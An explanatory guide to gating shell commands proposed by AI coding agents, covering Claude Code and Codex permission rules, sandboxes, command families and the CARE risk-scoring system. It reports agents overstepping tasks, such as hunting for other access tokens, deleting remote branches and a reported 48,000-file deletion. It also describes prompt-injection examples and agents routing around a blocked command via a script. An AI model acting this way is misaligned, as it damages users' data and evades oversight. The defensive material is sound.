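# Shell command gating for AI coding agents: command families, test evidence and the scale of possible harm

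## How coding agents use the shell and what a command gate does

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to read a codebase, edit files, run tests and report back. They do much of this work through the shell, a text interface to the operating system where a user types a line and the computer runs the programs named in it. Shell command gating means checking each command an agent proposes before it runs. The gate allows some commands, holds others for a decision and blocks the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have a gate that users can configure.

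Coding agents need a command gate because they can reach so much. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, including build tools, package managers and scripts. For example, an online shop's developers might keep its code and documentation in one repository and also have terminal access to the production database, which stores the live site's customers and orders. An agent started in that terminal can correct a spelling mistake in the documentation, but it can also empty the orders table unless something stops it.

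### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that at each step the model outputs either a final message to the user or a request to call a tool, and the shell is one of the tools. In Codex, a request to the shell tool contains the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

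Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in the shop's search module. Anthropic works through a very similar case in its documentation, and the steps run like this:

1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model responds with a request to run `npm test`, the usual command for running the tests of a JavaScript project.
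3. The harness checks the request. This is the gate. If the command passes, the harness hands it to the shell.
4. The shell runs the command, and the harness adds the output (three failures, say) to the conversation.
5. The model receives the longer conversation and produces its next request. It reads the relevant files, edits one of them and runs `npm test` again.
6. When the model responds without requesting a tool, the loop ends and the developer sees that last message.

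Anthropic's example finishes after four passes, but longer jobs need far more. Bolin says an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Few people would read hundreds of commands carefully, which is one reason harnesses automate the check.

The check in step 3 happens before the command runs, so the gate has to assess the command from its text and the context available to the harness. If the gate refuses the command, the loop continues, and the harness returns a rejection message in place of the output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be safer, or it may be the same action in another form, which the gate also has to detect. For example, the agent may write a short script to delete a folder that it could not delete directly.

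The developers of the shop could also write "never touch the production database" into the agent's standing instructions. That makes a harmful proposal less likely, but it is not a gate. Anthropic's documentation on permissions explains that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the rules whether or not the model has taken them in.

### The parts of a command line

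Gates work on the parts of a command, so a little shell vocabulary is necessary. One line contains most of it:

`git log --oneline main && npm test`

The first word, `git`, is the program, which records the history of the repository. The next word, `log`, is a subcommand, which selects what the program does, in this case listing past changes. `--oneline` is a flag, an option that adjusts the behaviour, here by printing each change on a single line. `main` is an argument that names the branch, or line of development, whose history Git should list. The `&&` runs a second command only if the first succeeds, and the whole line is a compound command. A semicolon instead runs commands one after another whether or not the earlier ones succeed, and a vertical bar passes the output of one command to the next.

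Any of these parts can determine whether a command is harmful. `git log` only reads, whereas `git push` sends changes to the copy of the repository that the whole team uses. `find` searches for files, but with the flag `-delete` it erases the ones it finds. A compound command can contain both harmless and harmful commands, so Claude Code runs it without a prompt only if every command in it qualifies.

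### Allow, ask and deny

Each check has one of three outcomes. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, an ask rule holds it for confirmation and a deny rule blocks it. Docker's *Permissions* lists the same three outcomes for another vendor's agent. For the shop, a sensible start would be to allow `git log` and `npm test`, ask before `git push` and deny the program that opens a connection to the production database. Recognising these commands in the text is a separate problem that is harder than it looks.

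An "ask" decision can go to the developer or to a second AI model. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness displays the command and waits for the developer to approve or refuse it. The developer can also tell the harness to stop asking about similar commands. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode instead of manual mode. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews most actions in the developer's place and blocks the risky ones. A command that matches an explicit ask rule still goes to the developer.

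Whoever decides, a gate can let a harmful command through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false block). Denying every command would prevent all misses but make the agent useless, so designing a gate largely means trading one error against the other.

### Sandboxes and approval rules

Allow, ask and deny rules control whether a command starts, while a sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the command can reach once it is running. OpenAI separates the two in Codex, where the sandbox sets the technical boundaries and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop before crossing them. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* summarize the distinction in two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

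The shop example shows why a team would want both an approval rule and a sandbox. Suppose an allow rule covers `npm test`, and one of the test scripts contains a faulty clean-up step that deletes files in the developer's home folder. The rule would let the command run because its text is exactly what the team approved. A sandbox that confines writing to the repository would block the deletion, because its limits apply to the command and everything it starts.

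If the agent proposes to delete the payments module, the sandbox offers no protection, because that folder is inside the repository, where the agent needs write access to do its job. An approval rule can still hold the command for a person to review.

The sandbox also affects which commands need approval. Codex runs commands inside the sandbox without interruption and sends those that need to go beyond it through the approval process. Claude Code can likewise run sandboxed commands without a prompt. Its sandbox is off by default, according to the UT Austin slides, so developers who haven't turned it on rely on approval alone.

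### Why an agent proposes a harmful command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the task and works towards it but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In the shop, an agent told to speed up the search page might find an administrator's password and use it to change the production database directly.

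An agent can also misjudge how far an action's effects extend, which engineers call its blast radius. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that assumes a resource is used only for testing when other people share it. For instance, a database with "test" in its name might also be used by the live shop.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. For example, the documentation of a software package that the shop depends on could include an instruction for agents to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation".

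Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic's examples of real incidents include an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and one that attempted to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. It also wrote that it did not see misaligned models acting this way in practice, though it tests each new model for such behaviour. This was one company's judgement of its own models, made when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer in auto mode, and is not a finding about later models or other companies' agents.

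The gate should block the action in all four cases, because overwriting the shared history of the payments module does the same damage whether the cause was zeal or sabotage. But the cause does affect how far the gate can trust the text of a command. An agent that makes an honest mistake will probably write the deletion in its ordinary form, which a simple rule will catch. An attacker who controls the agent through planted instructions can choose a form that the rule does not cover. The UT Austin slides therefore describe text-matching deny rules as guardrails against accidents and leave anything more determined to the sandbox.

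### The reported deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) relays the developer's account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The agent's task was to refresh a copy of the project. The existing script could not update it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed these links and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old copy; the developer identified the rest as live files.

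The deletions extended to the folder where Git stores the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The agent reported the damage after the script finished, in the message quoted in the title of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone and that the first ten of eleven repair tasks had gone well.

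All of this is the user's account. Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" and reports that the Reddit post is gone. Several other outlets carried the story, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both retell TechRadar's coverage, so the additional reports add little evidence.

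Antipov reports that Claude Code's sandbox did not work on Windows at the time of the incident, and this is one detail that has separate support. Anthropic's documentation, in a version from May 2026, lists macOS, Linux and WSL2 (a way of running Linux inside Windows) as the systems on which the sandbox works, and describes support for Windows itself as planned. Even a working sandbox would have helped only if the live files lay outside the folders that the agent had permission to change.

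If the account is accurate, the agent clearly made an honest mistake about how much its deletion would affect. The user had asked it to update the mirror, and the agent chose to delete the old copy, using a script it had written itself. This kind of mistake is hard for any gate that reads commands to catch, because the command that starts a script need not mention the 614 links or the live files behind them.

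### Harm that arrives with the code

The deletion did its damage while the command was running, but an agent can also cause harm through commands that are individually safe. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits, and code can do damage long after the session ends.

The agent might tidy up the shop's payments module and introduce a regression, a fault in something that worked before. The shop would then charge a card twice when a customer's connection dropped and the browser resent the order. To make this change, the agent would read some files, edit one, run some tests and record the result in Git, and a command gate would be right to allow each step. The harm would begin when the team put the new version on the live site and the first customer lost a connection.

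In Anthropic's auto mode, such a change can get past a command gate because the agent can edit files inside the project without consulting the reviewing model. The rationale is that people can review the edits later through version control, which is reasonable as long as they do. Claude Code's undo function would not repair the damage, since it restores files but cannot reverse changes to databases or deployments.

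A code change therefore needs its own gate at the point where the team accepts it, and much of the evidence available there comes from tests. This makes the command `npm test` relevant to both gates. For the command gate, it is a routine request, and the main concern is what the test scripts might do to the machine. The gate on code changes uses the test output, whose value depends on which tests ran. If the agent ran only the tests for the search module, it can truthfully report that they all passed even though the double charge is still there.

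## How a rule recognises a command

A rule for `git push` works only if the harness can tell that a proposed command is a `git push`. Codex turns the command into a list of arguments and compares the start of that list with the rule's prefix. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the rule's pattern, which can contain wildcards. An allow rule also grants more in Codex than in Claude Code.

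### Prefix rules in Codex

Codex reads its rules from files whose names end in `.rules`. OpenAI's *Rules*, in a version from May 2026, calls the feature experimental. The shop's developers could write this rule to let the agent look at pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review on GitHub:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
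    justification = "Looking at pull requests changes nothing",
    match = ["gh pr view 12", "gh pr list"],
    not_match = ["gh pr merge 12", "gh pr --repo shop/site view 12"],
)
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line program. The rule matches any command that begins with `gh pr view` or `gh pr list`, whatever comes after, so it covers every pull request number. It does not match `gh pr merge 12`, which would accept a change into the shop's code.

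The last example in `not_match` also only views a pull request, but it has a flag where the rule requires `view` or `list`. The rule would apply only if the agent put the flag later in the command. The `match` and `not_match` lines are optional tests that Codex runs when it loads the file, so a developer can find a mistake before the rule takes effect.

Because Codex compares whole arguments, the prefix `["ls"]` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. A short prefix can still cover too much, as `["git"]` matches both `git log` and `git push`. Codex sometimes proposes a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI advises developers to review the suggested prefix carefully before accepting it.

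The possible decisions, from least to most strict, are `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, which correspond to allow, ask and deny. When several rules match, the strictest decision applies. The shop could therefore allow `["git"]` and set `["git", "push"]` to `prompt`, so that Codex asks about pushes but not other git commands. A rule with no `decision` line counts as `allow`, so a developer who wants to forbid a command has to set `decision` to `forbidden`.

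In Codex, `allow` means that the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A command that matches no rule can often still run within the sandbox's limits, and OpenAI describes rules files as one way to grant exceptions to those limits. `gh pr view` is a reasonable exception because it has to contact GitHub. In many cases, OpenAI considers a rule for one prefix a better fit than giving all sandboxed commands wider network access.

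OpenAI (2026) published part of its own rules file, which allows the same two `gh pr` subcommands. It also allows three subcommands (`get`, `describe` and `logs`) of `kubectl`, a program for managing software that runs across many machines. These three only inspect the system.

`npm test` is a harder case. The sandbox protects the developer's other files from a faulty test script, and an allow rule in Codex would remove this protection. If the shop's tests run properly inside the sandbox, the team is better off without a rule for them.

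### Text patterns in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the developers write their rules in a settings file. Assuming that the shop's production database runs on PostgreSQL, whose command-line program is `psql`, the file might contain:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git add *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(psql *)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the name of the tool that runs shell commands, and the pattern in parentheses describes the command. A star stands for any text, including spaces. A rule without a star matches one exact command.

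The space before the star is part of the pattern. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` and plain `ls`, but not `lsof`, because no space follows the letters `ls`. `Bash(ls*)` matches all three. The space serves the same purpose as the boundaries between arguments in Codex. Leaving it out is riskiest in an allow rule, where every extra match runs without approval. The sample settings in UT Austin's slides include the ask rule `Bash(git push*)`, where the missing space could at worst cause an unnecessary approval prompt.

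Anthropic recommends placing the star after the subcommand, as in `Bash(git log *)`, because the words before the first star are what limit the rule. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample allow list. That rule matches `git log --oneline main`, which only reads, but also `git merge main`, which changes the code. By October 2026, Claude Code showed a warning at startup about any allow rule with a star before the subcommand.

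Some commands begin with words that only affect how the real command runs. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests and stops them if they take longer than 30 seconds. Claude Code removes `timeout` and a few similar wrappers before matching, so the rule for `npm test` still applies. A command can also begin by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. Ask and deny rules for `npm test` still apply whatever the variable is, but an allow rule applies only if the variable is on a built-in list of safe ones.

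An allow rule in Claude Code removes the prompt for a command but keeps the command in the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission checks unless the developer chooses a mode that approves them automatically. The shop can therefore allow `npm test` and keep the sandbox's protection, as long as the sandbox is on.

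### Which rule wins in Claude Code

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If the team keeps `Bash(psql *)` as a deny rule and adds an allow rule for `psql` with the name of a harmless test database, the allow rule has no effect because the deny rule matches first. To permit the test database, the team would have to narrow the deny rule.

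Letting the strictest matching rule win makes exceptions awkward to write but a long list of rules easier to check. Someone who wants to know whether the agent may start `psql` can stop reading at the first deny rule that matches. Codex also works this way.

The rules can come from several places:

| Source of the rules | Where they apply |
|---|---|
| Managed settings, which an administrator deploys | Every project on the organisation's machines |
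| Command line | One session |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | One developer's work on this project |
| `.claude/settings.json`, shared through the repository | Everyone who works on this project |
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | All of one developer's projects |

For most settings, a value from a higher row replaces the values below it. But Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges the permission rules from all the files, then checks the combined list in the order deny, ask, allow. A deny rule in either a developer's personal settings or the shared project file therefore blocks a command that the other file allows.

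A developer who answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" can be surprised to see it again. Claude Code saves the answer as an allow rule in the developer's local file. But if the shop's shared file contains an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code prompts again at the next push because ask rules come before allow rules.

Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except those in the managed settings. Developers can install extensions called mods. In a session with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a command that a deny rule would otherwise block.

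Rules that arrive with a repository need extra care because a stranger may have written them. If the shop's developers download someone else's project, its settings file could contain an allow rule for a harmful command. Claude Code applies the ask and deny rules from a shared project file at once, but applies the allow rules only after the developer has marked the folder as trusted. Codex loads none of a project's rules until the developer trusts the project's configuration. It also lets an organisation's administrators set restrictive prefix rules that users cannot override.

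### Compound commands

An agent often joins several commands in one line, and a harness that looked only at the beginning of the line would judge the rest by its first command. In Codex, the problem starts even earlier. The agent may hand the whole line to a shell, in which case the argument list looks like this:

`["bash", "-lc", "git add . && git push"]`

The first argument is `bash`, the name of the shell, so no rule that begins with `git` would match. If the script is a simple chain of plain words joined by `&&`, `||` (which runs the next command only if the previous one fails), `;` or `|`, Codex splits it into separate commands and checks each against the rules. It then applies the strictest result to the whole line.

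Codex does not split a script that uses more advanced shell features, such as variables, wildcards, loops or redirection. It treats the entire script as one item that begins with `bash`, so an allow rule for one harmless command in the script cannot approve the whole script. OpenAI calls this behaviour conservative. For example, a rule for `["npm", "test"]` does not apply to `npm test > results.txt`, which uses redirection to save the test output in a file. What happens to that script depends on the sandbox and the approval policy.

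Claude Code also splits compound commands, including at line breaks and a single `&`. A part qualifies to run without a prompt if an allow rule matches it or Claude Code treats it as read-only. If any part matches an ask or deny rule, Claude Code holds or blocks the whole line. These rules also apply to commands inside a loop or another command. Anthropic gives the example of `echo "$(git clean -f)"`. The `echo` command only prints text, but the shell first runs `git clean`, which deletes files. An ask rule for `git clean` still applies.

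For `npm test > results.txt`, Claude Code checks the command and the file separately. The rule for `npm test` covers the command, and Claude Code checks `results.txt` against the rules for editing files. When Claude Code cannot parse a line, it does not split the line into separate commands to match against allow rules. The rule for `npm test` therefore does not approve `npm test &&`, which has nothing after the operator.

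A command line can be risky even when each command in it is harmless alone. `cd` moves to another folder and `git status` lists changed files, and Claude Code normally runs either without asking. But Git can run small programs, called hooks, that it finds in the folder where it starts, so in manual mode Claude Code asks before running a line that moves to a different folder and then runs Git there.

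### One line through both systems

Suppose the agent has corrected a page in the shop's documentation and proposes `git add . && git push`. The first command stages the changed files, marking them for inclusion in the next commit (a recorded set of changes). The second pushes existing commits. An agent would normally run `git commit` in between to record the staged files, but two commands are enough to show the checks. The team has allowed staging but wants to approve every push.

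| Step | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | `["git", "add"]` is `allow`; `["git", "push"]` is `prompt` | Allow `Bash(git add *)`; ask `Bash(git push *)` |
| Parts | `["git", "add", "."]` and `["git", "push"]` | `git add .` and `git push` |
| Result for staging | `allow` | Allow |
| Result for the push | `prompt` | Ask |
| Result for the line | `prompt` | Ask |

`Bash(git push *)` matches the push even though it has no arguments, because a final star after a space also covers the bare command. Both systems hold the whole line, including the staging command, until someone answers the approval prompt. If the developer approves it in Codex, the line runs outside the sandbox.

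If the team had set the push to `forbidden` in Codex or put it under `deny` in Claude Code, the harness would have rejected the whole line, and no files would have been staged. The agent could then have proposed `git add .` as a separate command, which would have passed.

The outcome is less predictable when the team has written no rule for pushes. The allow rule for staging cannot approve the line in either system, so the decision depends on the sandbox and approval policy in Codex, and on the permission mode in Claude Code. A push uses the network, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists network use among the actions for which Codex may have to ask. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model could approve the push without the developer seeing it first, which the ask rule prevents.

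### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist is a list of allow rules, and a denylist is a list of deny rules. Both will be incomplete because nobody can foresee every command an agent might propose, but a gap in an allowlist has very different consequences from a gap in a denylist.

If the shop allows `npm test` but forgets `npm run lint`, a common command for checking code style, the gate stops the agent from running a harmless command. This false block briefly interrupts the developer, but it is easy to notice and fix because the prompt shows which command lacks a rule.

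A gap in a denylist produces no such signal. If the team forgets a command that can change the production database, the denylist lets it through, and unless another check stops it, the developers may learn of the gap only when orders are missing. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 real denylists and found that 69.0 to 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block. They inferred each list's purpose from the operations it blocked, without interviewing the people who wrote it, so some of the gaps may have been deliberate.

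Most harnesses combine a denylist with an allowlist. In the common design that Chen and Lin describe, the harness checks the denylist first, then an allowlist of obviously harmless commands, and sends everything else to a person or a reviewing model. Sending a dangerous command that the denylist missed to a reviewer is much safer than letting it run unchecked, but the protection depends on the reviewer's judgement.

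An allowlist is safer than a denylist only if its rules are narrow. `Bash(git *)` in the allowlist would let the agent push, merge and delete branches without approval, unless an ask or deny rule covered those commands. A broad rule for a program that runs other code, such as `python`, would let the agent run almost anything.

For the shop, this suggests building the allowlist slowly, from commands the agent has needed. Deny rules are still useful for actions the agent should never take, such as opening the production database. But the team should also keep the production password out of the agent's reach, so that a command missing from the denylist cannot connect either.

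### Testing a rule file

A rule can be valid and still match the wrong commands, so the team should test its rules before relying on them. Codex has a command for this, which reports how the rules would apply to a given line:

`codex execpolicy check --pretty --rules shop.rules -- git push origin main`

Everything after the separate `--` is the command to check. The output contains the strictest decision and the rules that matched. If no rule matches, the output contains no decision, which can reveal a misspelt prefix. A developer who uses several rules files should name them all in the same check, since a stricter rule in another file can change the result. Codex loads its rules at startup, so it needs a restart after any change to them.

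In Claude Code, the first step is to confirm that the rules loaded. `/permissions` lists every rule and its source file, and `/status` shows which settings files are active. Claude Code skips a malformed rule and keeps the rest of the file. If the skipped rule denied `psql`, the agent has one restriction fewer than the team thinks. An interactive session displays a warning, but a non-interactive run started with `-p` does not. `claude doctor` lists the rejected entries, so it is worth running before the team uses a new settings file in automated jobs.

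The developers can then ask the agent to run commands that match the rules but do no damage if a rule fails. `psql --version` matches the deny rule `Bash(psql *)` but only prints a version number, so if the number appears, the rule is not working. `git push --dry-run` shows what a push would do without sending any changes, and it should trigger a prompt. They should also try `git add . && git push --dry-run` in a spare copy of the repository to confirm that the ask rule still applies when the push comes second.

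## Sorting commands into families by what they can do

No list of rules can cover every command, so it helps to write rules for command families. A family is a group of commands that do the same kind of thing, such as reading files or sending data over the network. Once developers decide how to treat a family, any new command in it has a sensible starting rule.

The table below combines several products' defaults and sample rules with two research classifications. No standard list exists, and another team could reasonably divide the commands differently. The starting rules are meant for use with the sandbox on and a developer available to answer prompts.

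| Family | Examples | Typical effect | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | `ls`, `grep`, `git status`, `kubectl get` | Reads files or the state of a system | Allow, except for passwords and keys |
| Local file changes | `mkdir`, `cp`, `mv` | Creates, moves or overwrites files | Allow inside the repository; ask elsewhere |
| Build and test | `npm test`, `npm run build` | Runs the project's own code | Allow inside the sandbox |
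| Local version control | `git add`, `git commit` | Changes the history on one machine | Allow; ask before discarding work |
| Remote version control | `git push`, `gh pr merge` | Changes the copy that the team shares | Ask; deny force pushes |
| Package installation | `npm install`, `pip install` | Downloads other people's code and may run it | Allow packages the project already lists; ask for new ones |
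| Network transfer | `curl`, `scp`, `rsync` | Moves data into or out of the machine | Ask, except for known addresses |
| Privilege and persistence | `sudo`, `crontab` | Gains wider rights or sets up programs to run later | Deny |
| Databases and infrastructure | `psql`, `kubectl delete` | Changes live data or services | Deny for production; ask for test systems |
| Deletion | `rm`, `find -delete`, `git clean` | Removes files, often permanently | Ask |

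The first and last rows are the least controversial. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that Copilot CLI, the company's terminal agent, runs read-only shell commands automatically and asks before running destructive ones. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes similar defaults for the code editor VS Code, where common read-only commands run without approval but `rm` and its Windows equivalent, `del`, need it.

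Package installation is harder to classify. A sample configuration from Zed, another code editor, allows `npm install` outright. Claude Code's auto mode was more restrictive as a research preview. It let the agent install packages the project had already declared but blocked downloading and running outside scripts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their task, rates `apt install` as critical, its highest risk level. The treatment differs partly because `npm install` normally puts packages in the project's folder, while `apt` installs software for the whole machine.

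UT Austin's sample settings require approval for every push, whereas Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in. For branches with names such as `production` or `release`, the reviewing model evaluates each push. Auto mode blocks force pushes, which can overwrite the team's shared history. The table uses the stricter rule because a text rule, unlike the reviewing model, cannot check what a push contains.

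Some commands belong to several families. `npm install` downloads code, writes files and can run scripts that come with a package. `git clean` is a version control command, but it deletes files. The safest approach is to apply the strictest relevant rule, as Codex and Claude Code do when several rules match.

Commands in the same family can also differ in how much harm they can do. *Overeager Coding Agents* sorts 55 agent actions into nine categories, then gives each action its own risk tier: 19 are low, 14 medium, 14 high and 8 critical. Reading a private key is critical even though it changes nothing. A force push is also critical, though it shares a category with much safer Git actions.

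### Why the subcommand is usually the right unit

Sorting commands into families by program is simple but often too coarse, because many of the programs developers use most are collections of tools. No single rule for `git` suits both `git status` and `git push`. The same is true of `kubectl`, which can display the software running on a cluster of machines (`kubectl get`) or remove it (`kubectl delete`).

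*Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding framework whose formula for shell commands checks only the head of each command, normally the program's name, against an approved list. A compound command passes if every head is on the list. Under a check like this, a team that approves `git` also approves pushes. A team that leaves it out has to answer a prompt for every `git status`, and the paper warns that this makes the agent an obstacle.

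Rules based on the subcommand avoid this choice. Microsoft's sample settings approve `git status` and commands that start with `git show`, and Zed's approve `build`, `test` and three other subcommands of `cargo`, Rust's build tool.

A third option is to allow the whole program except its worst subcommand. GitHub's example allows all Git commands except `git push`. This protects the shared repository, but the agent can still delete a local branch or run `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. The exclusion is in effect a small denylist, and the team may have forgotten to include other harmful commands.

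Sometimes even the subcommand is too coarse a category, because a flag can change what it does. Zed's sample also approves `git branch`, which lists branches but deletes one when the agent adds `-D`. Claude Code has built-in checks for some flags like this. It treats `find` as read-only, but in manual mode it still prompts for `find -delete`, even if the developer has allowed `find`. It also runs `ps aux`, which lists running programs, without prompting, but prompts for `ps auxe` because the extra `e` can print environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

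A practical method is to classify a command by its subcommand, then check for flags that move it into another family. For programs without subcommands, such as `find` and `curl`, the family depends entirely on the flags and arguments.

### OpenAI's rules for `gh` and `kubectl`

The internal rules that OpenAI published in May 2026, which exempt a few `gh` and `kubectl` commands from the sandbox, show subcommand rules in real use:

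| Program | Allowed subcommands | OpenAI's stated reason | Related commands that the rules do not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh` | `pr view`, `pr list` | Read-only inspection of pull requests | `gh pr merge`, `gh pr close` |
| `kubectl` | `get`, `describe`, `logs` | Inspection of resources for debugging | `kubectl delete`, `kubectl apply` |

The number of words in a rule depends on how the program organises its commands. A rule for `kubectl get` needs only two words, but a rule for `gh pr` would cover both viewing and merging pull requests, so the rule for GitHub's program includes a third word.

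OpenAI wants harmless everyday commands to run smoothly and riskier ones to stop for review. The published rules neither forbid `kubectl delete` nor exempt it from the usual limits.

The information these five subcommands read can be sensitive. `kubectl get` can retrieve stored passwords, and the logs of the shop's payments service might contain customers' details. Before copying OpenAI's rules, the shop would need to limit what the agent's account can read on the cluster.

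A command that only reads can also start another program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions drawn mainly from building one harness, gives the example of a cluster tool whose configuration names a program to run. The catalogue also sets conditions for treating `git status` or `git log` as read-only. For example, no option may redirect Git to another folder or configuration, and the same line may not change directory. Claude Code's manual mode also prompts when a line combines a directory change with a Git command. Joshi accepts that the catalogue's conditions lead to more prompts.

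### How CARE turns a family into a score

Subcommand rules give a yes-or-no match. CARE, a research system from July 2026, instead scores each command between 0 and 1 and uses the score to allow it, deny it or issue a warning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it for Linux shell commands proposed by AI agents. The appendix to *CARE* contains enough of the numbers to work through examples by hand.

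CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, for instance by unwrapping a command inside `bash -c "..."`. It then parses the result into a tree of programs, arguments and operators without running anything. From this tree it calculates a structure score, which is the highest value that applies:

- 0.05 for an ordinary pipe from one program to another
- 0.30 for a command inside another command, or 0.60 if the nesting is deeper
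- 0.90 for `eval`, which runs text as a command
- 1.00 for a pipe into a program that runs code, such as `bash` or `python`

If CARE cannot parse the command and finds a high-risk word in it, it denies the command immediately.

CARE's next step comes closest to sorting commands into families. It looks up the program in a list of about 250 and assigns it to one of nine risk classes, each with a base score. Programs not on the list get a default.

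| Class | Base score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0.00 | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` |
| Local write | 0.15 | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` |
| Network fetch | 0.40 | `curl`, `rsync`, `scp` |
| Running other commands | 0.60 | `bash`, `eval` |
| Sensitive write | 0.70 | Writing to the system folder `/etc` |
| Privileges or permissions | 0.75 | `sudo`, `chmod` |
| Persistence | 0.80 | `crontab`, `systemctl` |
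| Resource abuse | 0.85 | A program that endlessly copies itself |
| Destructive | 1.00 | `rm -rf /`, `shred` |
| Unknown program | 0.35 | Anything not on the list |

Flags, targets and context can add to the base score, up to a maximum of 1:

`class score = min(1, base score + additions)`

In CARE, the `777` in `chmod 777` increases the command's score because it gives everyone full access to a file. Seven groups of programs also have their own checks. For example, `dd`, which copies raw data, moves to the destructive class if it writes directly to a disk. `git` and `kubectl` are not in these groups, so by the published formula `git status` and `git push` start from the same base score, and other parts of CARE have to distinguish them.

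The path score reflects where the command acts. Files in the project folder or a temporary folder score 0. Reading from a system folder such as `/etc` scores 0.10, but writing there scores 0.70. A file of cloud passwords scores 0.85 for both reading and writing, since reading it is enough to leak its contents. The most critical files, including the one that stores the system's password data, score 1.00. If a command names several paths, CARE takes the highest score.

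CARE also compares the command with 139 patterns of risky behaviour, such as downloading a script and running it. Each pattern has a confidence value, which CARE multiplies by a weight for the pattern's source. The weight is 1.00 for MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods), 0.85 for GTFOBins (a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse) and 0.60 for patterns the researchers added. The highest result becomes the pattern score.

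The final score is a weighted sum:

`score = 0.30 × class + 0.30 × path + 0.30 × pattern + 0.10 × structure`

Below 0.15, CARE allows the command. From 0.15 up to 0.35 it issues a warning, and at 0.35 or above it denies the command.

### Three commands worked through

`cat /etc/os-release` prints the machine's Linux version. `echo x >> /etc/profile` adds a line to a file that the shell runs when users log in, which is one way to make unwanted code run repeatedly. `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies the contents of a build folder to another machine.

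| Part of the score | Weight | `cat /etc/os-release` | `rsync` to another machine | `echo x >> /etc/profile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Path | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Pattern | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **0.03** | **0.345** | **0.42** |
| **Result** | | **Allow** | **Warn** | **Deny** |

The `rsync` scores come from a trace that Liu and colleagues published. The other two are calculations from the appendix that assume no additions and no matching pattern. A match would only raise the total for the write to `/etc/profile`, so CARE would deny it either way.

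CARE then turns a warning into a denial if the evidence includes a strong match with a catalogued pattern, a high score in one of the most dangerous classes, a write to a protected path or any access to a secret. This step is needed for commands such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints cloud passwords. That command's class score is 0, so the path score alone gives a total of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and only the check for secrets turns the warning into a denial.

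If none of these conditions holds, a language model uses the evidence to classify the command as "safe" or "dangerous". It is instructed to choose "dangerous" when unsure. In the published trace, it approved the `rsync` command.

### How well CARE performed

Liu and colleagues collected 1,862 commands, used 1,313 to tune the system and kept 549 for the test. They kept commands from the same template in the same set, so that CARE could not do well just because the test commands closely resembled the tuning commands. The test set contained 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public collections of attacks, and 329 safe ones, mostly from a collection of ordinary shell commands with English descriptions.

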